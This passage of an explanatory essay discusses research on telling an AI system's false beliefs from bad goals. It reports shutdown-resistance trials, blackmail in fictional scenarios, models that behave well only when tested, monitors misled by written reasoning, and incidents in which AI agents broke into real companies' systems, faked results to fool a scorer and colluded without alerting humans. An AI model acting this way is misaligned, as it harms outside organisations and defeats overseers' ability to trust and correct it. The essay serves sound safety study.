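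Bellot and colleagues also work out how the limits change when their assumptions are only roughly true. With the original assumptions, the AI might think A up to 40 percentage points better than B for the new patients, or B up to 80 points better than A. If its beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong, these limits widen to 55 and 88 points in their illustration. They then consider an AI that pursues its own idea of health instead of the measure in the record. If that idea agrees with the measure at least 90 per cent of the time when the measure shows a patient to be well, the limits are 64 and 82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measure, both limits are 100 points, and he can learn nothing from the record about the AI's next decision.

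### How much harm the AI thinks it does

Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harming a patient if she would have done better under a different one. Suppose an observer wants to know how many patients the medical AI believes it harms by prescribing B. In training, B works for every patient with healthy blood pressure, so it can't harm any of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients, who make up 60 per cent of the total. The AI thinks B harms 20 per cent of all its patients if it believes A would help a different third from B, but none if it believes both treatments help the same third. The record fits both beliefs because no patient receives both treatments.

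The paper's introduction says that behaviour alone can't reveal how an AI views the harm it does. This is too strong, because the paper goes on to prove limits on that view, and they can be narrow. If B worked for 98 per cent of patients, a grounded AI could not believe that it harmed more than 2 per cent of them. (That figure follows from the definition of harm in the proof. The formula printed in the theorem doesn't match the definition, apparently by mistake.)

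The stronger claim does hold for one kind of fairness, in which a decision is fair if the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Whatever the AI does, an observer can never rule out that it believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

### Tests that a system can recognise

The medical AI does not behave differently because someone is watching. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers systems that might. The paper argues that a finite set of tests can't distinguish an aligned system, which behaves as intended everywhere, from one that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. It makes three assumptions:

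1. The tests cover only some of the interactions that the system could have.
2. Systems can respond to clues that a test is under way.
3. Some pair of systems behaves identically in every tested interaction and differently elsewhere.

It follows that the tests can't distinguish between those two systems. But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, since two systems that behave identically in every test will get the same results. The second assumption makes the third more believable, but the proof doesn't need it. A system that couldn't tell when it was being tested would also pass if it misbehaved only in response to a question that nobody had asked.

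Santos-Grueiro accepts that the result is conditional and that tests remain useful. The theorem doesn't address how often training produces systems that behave well only in tests. If a hospital observes its nurses only when their supervisor is present, it can't distinguish a good nurse from one who behaves well only in front of her supervisor. But if it has reason to think that nurses of the second kind are rare, a good record under supervision is still reassuring.

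A second, more informative result in the paper shows that a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use only to the extent that it can tell them apart. Suppose the two are equally common and the available clues allow a system to guess correctly 55 per cent of the time. The probability of any given action can then differ between them by at most 10 percentage points. If the clues carry no information, it can't differ at all. Developers therefore have good reason to make tests realistic, but a difference of 10 percentage points would still be too large for a hospital worried about poisoning. Anything the system can observe also counts as a clue, including how much harm it has the opportunity to do. It may therefore recognise a test just from the lack of a convincing chance to do serious harm.

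Santos-Grueiro illustrates the argument with simulated agents crossing a bridge over lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in real use. One agent is careful everywhere, while another aims to save steps and takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs, the careful agent failed in 0.009 per cent of tests and the other in 0.008 per cent. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the other 48.381 per cent.

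The paper also describes a third agent, which uses the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. It would fail out of ignorance, whereas the agent that takes the shortcut fails because of what it wants. An observer who recorded only which agents passed and which ended in the lava could mistake one for the other, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. Removing the guardrails during testing would make both agents fail, but the observer would have to look at their routes to see why.

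To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to output a label for refusing when its instructions signalled a test and a label for complying when they signalled real use. On new questions with the original instructions, it chose the right label every time. When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, it chose the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 trials. It usually produced no valid label, and when it did produce one, it was almost always the label for refusing, whichever setting the instructions described. The model had learned to recognise particular wording rather than tests in general. The experiment proves that such a system can exist, but gives no reason to expect that ordinary training would produce one.

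### Honesty, kindness and a bad cake

Other researchers have tried to infer what language models value from their choices. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw on work by Joselowitz and colleagues that applies IRL to models trained on human feedback. Murthy and Zhao's team gave language models short stories in which someone asks a speaker for an opinion, for example on a cake that the person asking has baked. Each story gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, and the model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

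The researchers then fitted a model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech in people. In this model, the speaker follows the softmax formula, and the value of a remark is a weighted sum of three things: how informative it is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as someone who cares about honesty or kindness. The researchers found the weights that best explain the choices, much as Abbeel and Ng's method finds weights for features of driving.

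A polite remark can also depend on the speaker's beliefs. Someone who says "not amazing" about a terrible cake may be sparing the baker's feelings, or may think the phrase simply means "terrible". Murthy and colleagues therefore asked each language model separately which descriptions were true of which star ratings, and used the answers in the fitting. This removes one source of confusion, but they still had to assume how the language model predicts a listener will interpret the remark.

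Nobody knows the true weights, so the researchers checked the fitted weights indirectly. On choices held back from the fitting, these weights gave an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for weights picked at random, which is a very weak baseline. The researchers also instructed the language models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or both, to test whether the weights would shift in the expected direction. The weight on information rose and fell as expected, and it changed more than it did in people given similar instructions.

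The results for kindness are harder to interpret. When the researchers told the language models to make the listener feel good, the inferred weight on the listener's feelings was low, and the weight on how the speaker comes across was high. Murthy and colleagues see this as a sign of sycophancy, or flattery. But the models had been told to be kind, so the method may instead have misclassified that assigned goal as a concern with appearances. Murthy and colleagues suggest applying the method to models deliberately trained to flatter, which would be a better test because the correct answer would be known.

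The researchers also followed two smaller models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through eight training runs. Feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight the models gave to information, as the researchers had predicted from the way the data were made. Feedback that emphasised harmlessness generally raised the weight on the listener's feelings. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback, so a developer who knew only what the final stage of training rewarded would have missed much of what shaped the result.

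### Looking for the agent's own map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both an agent's behaviour and evidence from inside the system. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, to find its way through grids of 49 to 225 squares. The agent could see the whole grid and its instructions stated the goal, so the researchers could calculate the best moves and check its choices against them. It chose a best move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

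When Arghal and colleagues blocked the agent's way with a locked door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. They suspect that the language model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. If so, the agent's moves fit two explanations. It may have believed that it would need the key, or it may have come to want keys whether or not it expected to need them.

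To find out what the agent believed about the grid, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the language model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was less accurate about walls. The researchers treated the probe's predictions as the agent's own map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on that map. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of commitment to the goal, explain a substantial share of the agent's mistakes.

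An observer of the two nurses would want this kind of evidence, but the figure probably overstates what the researchers learned about the agent's beliefs. Some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance, because there are only four moves and often more than one is right. The researchers also trained the probe to predict the real grid, so an error in its map may be the probe's mistake rather than the agent's. On average, about 87 per cent of the agent's moves fitted the real grid, while 82.5 per cent fitted the map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to picking a single most likely position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several positions, the map explained more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to fit the map by chance.

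Timing is a further difficulty, because the researchers read the map before the language model began to reason about its move. The probe's accuracy fell from 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent after it, perhaps because the model's internal activity had shifted from the layout of the grid to the choice of the next step. The agent may also have corrected some of its early mistakes about the grid while reasoning.

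Finally, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the agent's beliefs. They replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the move. Changing one layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The researchers could not yet correct the agent's map and watch it take the right path, the way someone can get the mistaken nurse to put the jar down by telling her what is in it.

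## What have investigators found when AI systems did harm?

Investigators can rerun an AI system, unlike a person, from a point before it did harm. They use the record of what it did and change something it had read. If the system no longer does the harm when it is given the truth, a false belief probably played a part. Investigators can also read the reasoning that the system wrote as it worked, and look for signs of its beliefs in its internal activity.

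### Finishing the task or staying switched on

Some of the simplest cases come from experiments on whether a system will let people shut it down. For *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. In the set-up described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), each model had a series of questions to answer and learned partway through that asking for the next one would start a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later questions anyway. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish.

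A model that resisted shutdown may have wanted to stay switched on, or it may have wanted only to follow its instructions and believed that they put answering the questions ahead of allowing the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* favours the second explanation, a false belief. The company's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team changed the prompt to say that complying with a shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

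Resistance fell when Palisade made its instructions increasingly emphatic, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Models were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues call this surprising. Confusion about priorities wouldn't obviously predict it, since developers usually train models to give the system prompt more weight.

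The two teams disagree less than these results suggest. One of Palisade's researchers says the team never claimed to have found a general wish to survive, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind agrees with them that a drive to finish the task explains much of the resistance. The clarified prompt can't rule out a wish to survive, because a model that wanted to survive, but wanted even more to follow clear instructions, would also have accepted the shutdown. Researchers could separate these motives by threatening to shut a model down after it had answered the last question, when a model that cared only about the task would have no reason to resist.

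*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results from twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also questions whether such trials support the much stronger prediction that future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be a catastrophe.

### Four break-ins and a changed verdict

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

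Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's, then copied and altered the company's user records. An internal research model broke into several unrelated systems after its assigned target went offline, but stopped when it recognised it had reached a real company.

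Anthropic at first blamed a false belief. It said the models had mostly mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, that none had pursued a goal of its own, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A longer assessment that September added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In it, Anthropic revised its view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said.

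The new assessment describes two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. Recklessness is a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The callous nurse, for example, doesn't want the patient dead but will accept a large risk of killing him. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, so the agent's aim helps to create a false belief. An observer who treats beliefs and objectives as separate inputs to the planner will struggle to describe such an agent, because correcting the belief leaves in place the aim that helped to produce it.

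### Excuses in the record

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Early on, it noticed signs of the real internet and wrote that publishing the software there would be a real attack and therefore unacceptable. In its next step, it decided that it was probably in a simulation. When security companies' scanners installed the software, it took them for part of the exercise.

To find out whether the model could have known better, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information the model had received, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of real systems only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the model's bias, because the model had read that it had no internet access, which gave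 it a good reason to doubt that the systems were real. The copies had no such reason. Designers also try to make such exercises realistic. But the model never systematically checked whether the systems were real, even as its plan moved further from anything a normal exercise would require.

The investigators also stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. About 180 actions later, the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, and it was near zero when the model published the software. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated throughout, so a model that weighed the evidence fairly should have become more likely to acknowledge this possibility.

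Its answers also depended on who would read them. When the investigators described a question as a private note that no operator would see, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When they asked why it was carrying on after conceding some risk, it withdrew the concession 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 per cent of the time. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then reduced this to 1 or 2 per cent when challenged. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of a settled belief.

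Evidence from inside the model is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained a signal that they were real. The translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as only suggestive. A related signal, that the model was building a justification for continuing, appeared in 4 per cent of its reassuring answers. The model argued in each of these answers that its surroundings were simulated, so the signal could simply describe that argument.

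A model's written reasoning can mislead a reader. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1 per cent of what Mythos 5 did. When the investigators removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

### Real or a test?

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the break-ins. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

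An earlier experiment seemed to suggest the opposite. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put models in fictional companies where a model could, for example, blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. One model blackmailed far more often in runs where it had written that the situation was real than in runs where it had written that it was a test.

Neither comparison shows that a belief caused the behaviour, because the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into. A model may decide on a break-in first and then write that nobody will get hurt, so that the decision produces the stated belief. A model that is already wary of blackmail may look harder for signs of a test. Or an implausible detail may appear in only some runs and affect both what the model writes and what it does. The simulated break-ins pose a further problem, because a model that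 called its surroundings fake was right.

### Changing one belief at a time

To avoid this problem, investigators can decide for themselves what the model reads. Anthropic went back to points shortly before the harm, edited the record and let each model continue:

| Model | What the investigators changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs at the point where it chose its plan |
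| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that it had reached the live internet | Never published the software by the original route |
| Internal research model | Wrote into its reasoning that the company was real | Stopped in 100% of runs, against 5.5% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Acted against the company in about 67% of runs, against 69% without the change |
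| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in about 23% of runs, mostly just by reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted against it |

Mythos 5 behaved much as the callous nurse would. Harming real companies was not its goal, because it stopped when told outright that the companies were real. In 22 per cent of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software instead. But it carried on when it had only a strong hint that the companies were real.

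A well-meaning agent might do the same if the hints hardly changed its mind. Suppose that succeeding in an exercise is worth 1 to each of two agents. One values harming a real company at −10, so it should go ahead only while it thinks the chance of causing that harm is below about 9 per cent. The other values the harm at −1 and will go ahead until the chance reaches 50 per cent. Both go ahead at 5 per cent and stop when they are certain they would harm a real company. Investigators could distinguish them only by getting each to believe the chance is between 9 and 50 per cent.

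It isn't clear that the hints did this. When choosing its plan, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs with the hints, compared with about 11 per cent without. But a model can mention a possibility that it thinks very unlikely. When the investigators asked it directly about real-world effects, it acknowledged them in only 17 per cent of runs with the hints and 10 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. The model's answers just after it had chosen its plan support this more firmly than the experiment does, because it usually acknowledged the risk and the original run still went ahead.

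Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. It knew that the company was real but thought it had authorisation, which it claimed in 75 per cent of its answers when asked. More proof that the company was real therefore did not change its behaviour, but notices forbidding access did. An observer who tested only whether the model knew its target was real would have concluded that it was willing to attack anyone.

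The model's belief about authorisation does little to excuse its actions, however. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation, it always answered that nobody had. In the reruns, it raised the question of ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5 per cent of the time, so it may have had no view on the matter until someone asked. When given three possible descriptions of the company's system, it put an average probability of 25 per cent on the one in which it was attacking a real company unconnected with the exercise.

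### The model that stopped

The internal research model most resembles the mistaken nurse. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and stopped when it recognised a real company. It also seemed reluctant to go on at all. When the investigators changed its instructions to let it give up on a broken task without penalty, it abandoned the task in every run soon after its target went offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 had shown similar reluctance. It tried to give up eight times before and during its attack, but a fault in the set-up prevented it.

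But the research model had also weighed the evidence badly. It classed 31 per cent of what it found during its tests as signs of a real system, while a separate copy classed 66 per cent of the same material that way. When the investigators replayed the tests, it wrongly decided in 75 per cent of runs that the internet was a simulation. When they asked about this, it was more candid than Mythos 5 and always admitted at least some bias.

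In a further experiment, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. The model never attacked the real targets, but it always began to search for others that might be simulated. Telling the mistaken nurse what is in the jar solves the problem, because she then has no reason to look for something to give. But the model still had a task that it couldn't complete or abandon, so it might eventually have mistaken another real company for part of the exercise.

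The model's decision to stop was also lucky. Anthropic had said in July that the behaviour it most wanted to see had appeared only in its latest model. But when investigators reran that model from the moment of recognition, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If each further group of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If whatever made it continue once would make it continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

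All these reruns keep the earlier part of the record, so a model may continue partly because it can see that it has already begun. They also come from the company that built the models, although METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The misconfiguration can't explain everything Mythos 5 has done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test that deliberately gave it internet access.

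### Wrong about the scorer

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents were taking a test in which each had to break into a practice target using one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

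Wijk and colleagues judge that the main motive was to understand the test's automatic scorer. The agents had already worked out answers that would pass, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had not used the specified weakness. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's private data. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. It judged this to be the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

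The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work. OpenAI's version didn't, so they could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had. If someone had told them this, most would have lost their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, but they would have cheated on the test instead. Like the nurse who kills for an inheritance that she will never receive, they acted on a false belief, but their goal was already bad.

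Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test, which would have been a better excuse. Many wrote that what they were doing was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Most carried on, including one that reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none went on to do so.

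These admissions are better evidence than Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation, because they count against the agents that made them. The agents did try to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contain small faked results. But as far as the investigators could tell, the agents did this to fool the automatic scorer and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

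It is less clear what the agents ultimately wanted. An agent that cared only about its own score should not have risked it for the others, yet some agents ruined their own chances in order to run experiments that could only help the rest. One of them had decided that its own prospects were already close to nothing, so it would have had little to lose even if it cared little about its peers. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some circumstances, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

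Researchers at the University of California found AI models acting to protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that they suggested several explanations, including a general aversion to harming other agents and imitation of how people protect one another. These motives would lead to much the same behaviour.

The investigation also had fewer ways than Anthropic's to check what the agents wrote. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues could not query, so they could not change one of its beliefs and rerun it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although the other 5 per cent of the agents ran on that same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the researchers warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

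They did not study how the agents came to have these motives. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate this after serious incidents by tracing motives back to training. Anthropic tested Claude models in a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of the eight ordinary models attacked Hugging Face. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged it to earn high scores by unintended means, and that version attacked in 38 per cent of runs. This fits the idea that OpenAI's agents had learned to pursue scores in general, but the result comes from a different company's models.

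### Errors without a goal

An AI system can also do harm because its behaviour is erratic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the errors a model makes consistently from those that vary between attempts, and reports that errors become less consistent the longer models reason and act. Consistent errors suggest a wrong goal or a settled false belief, while inconsistent ones suggest a fault in the planner.

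Erratic behaviour can't explain the attack on Hugging Face, because hundreds of agents chose the same target, divided up the work and kept at it for many hours. The evidence from the break-ins by Claude models is more mixed. Mythos 5 pursued one plan through most of its nearly 1,900 actions, but chance seems to have largely determined whether the research model stopped when it recognised a real company.

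Anthropic found a clearer planning fault when it inserted a reminder that the model should touch only the systems named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 per cent after one further step of its own work, and 40 per cent after three. The reminder was still in its context, and nothing suggests that its goal had changed in those three steps, so it may have still had the rule but stopped applying it. The other two models that Anthropic studied closely showed the same pattern.

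An observer with only the original record would have seen the model ignore the limits of its task for hours, and could reasonably have inferred that it didn't care about them. The 90 per cent figure suggests that it cared to some extent, but the model may instead obey whatever it has read most recently.

### Planting the answer

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn against reading too much into behaviour like this. They compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and credited the animals with more human traits than the evidence supported. The same caution applies to statements that seem to excuse a model's behaviour. A model that writes that it is in a simulation may be continuing a familiar kind of text rather than expressing a belief that guides what it does. Investigators can partly test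 this by changing the supposed belief, rerunning the scenario and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Another way to check the investigators' methods is to try them on a system whose objective somebody already knows. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three succeeded. Those three teams could examine the model's internal activity and its training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model.

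That experiment tested whether investigators can find a bad objective, but not whether they can tell one from a false belief. To test whether they can tell the difference, researchers could train one model to believe that every company it meets is simulated, and another to care very little whether the companies are real. They could then give investigators a record of a break-in by each model and ask which model had the false belief.
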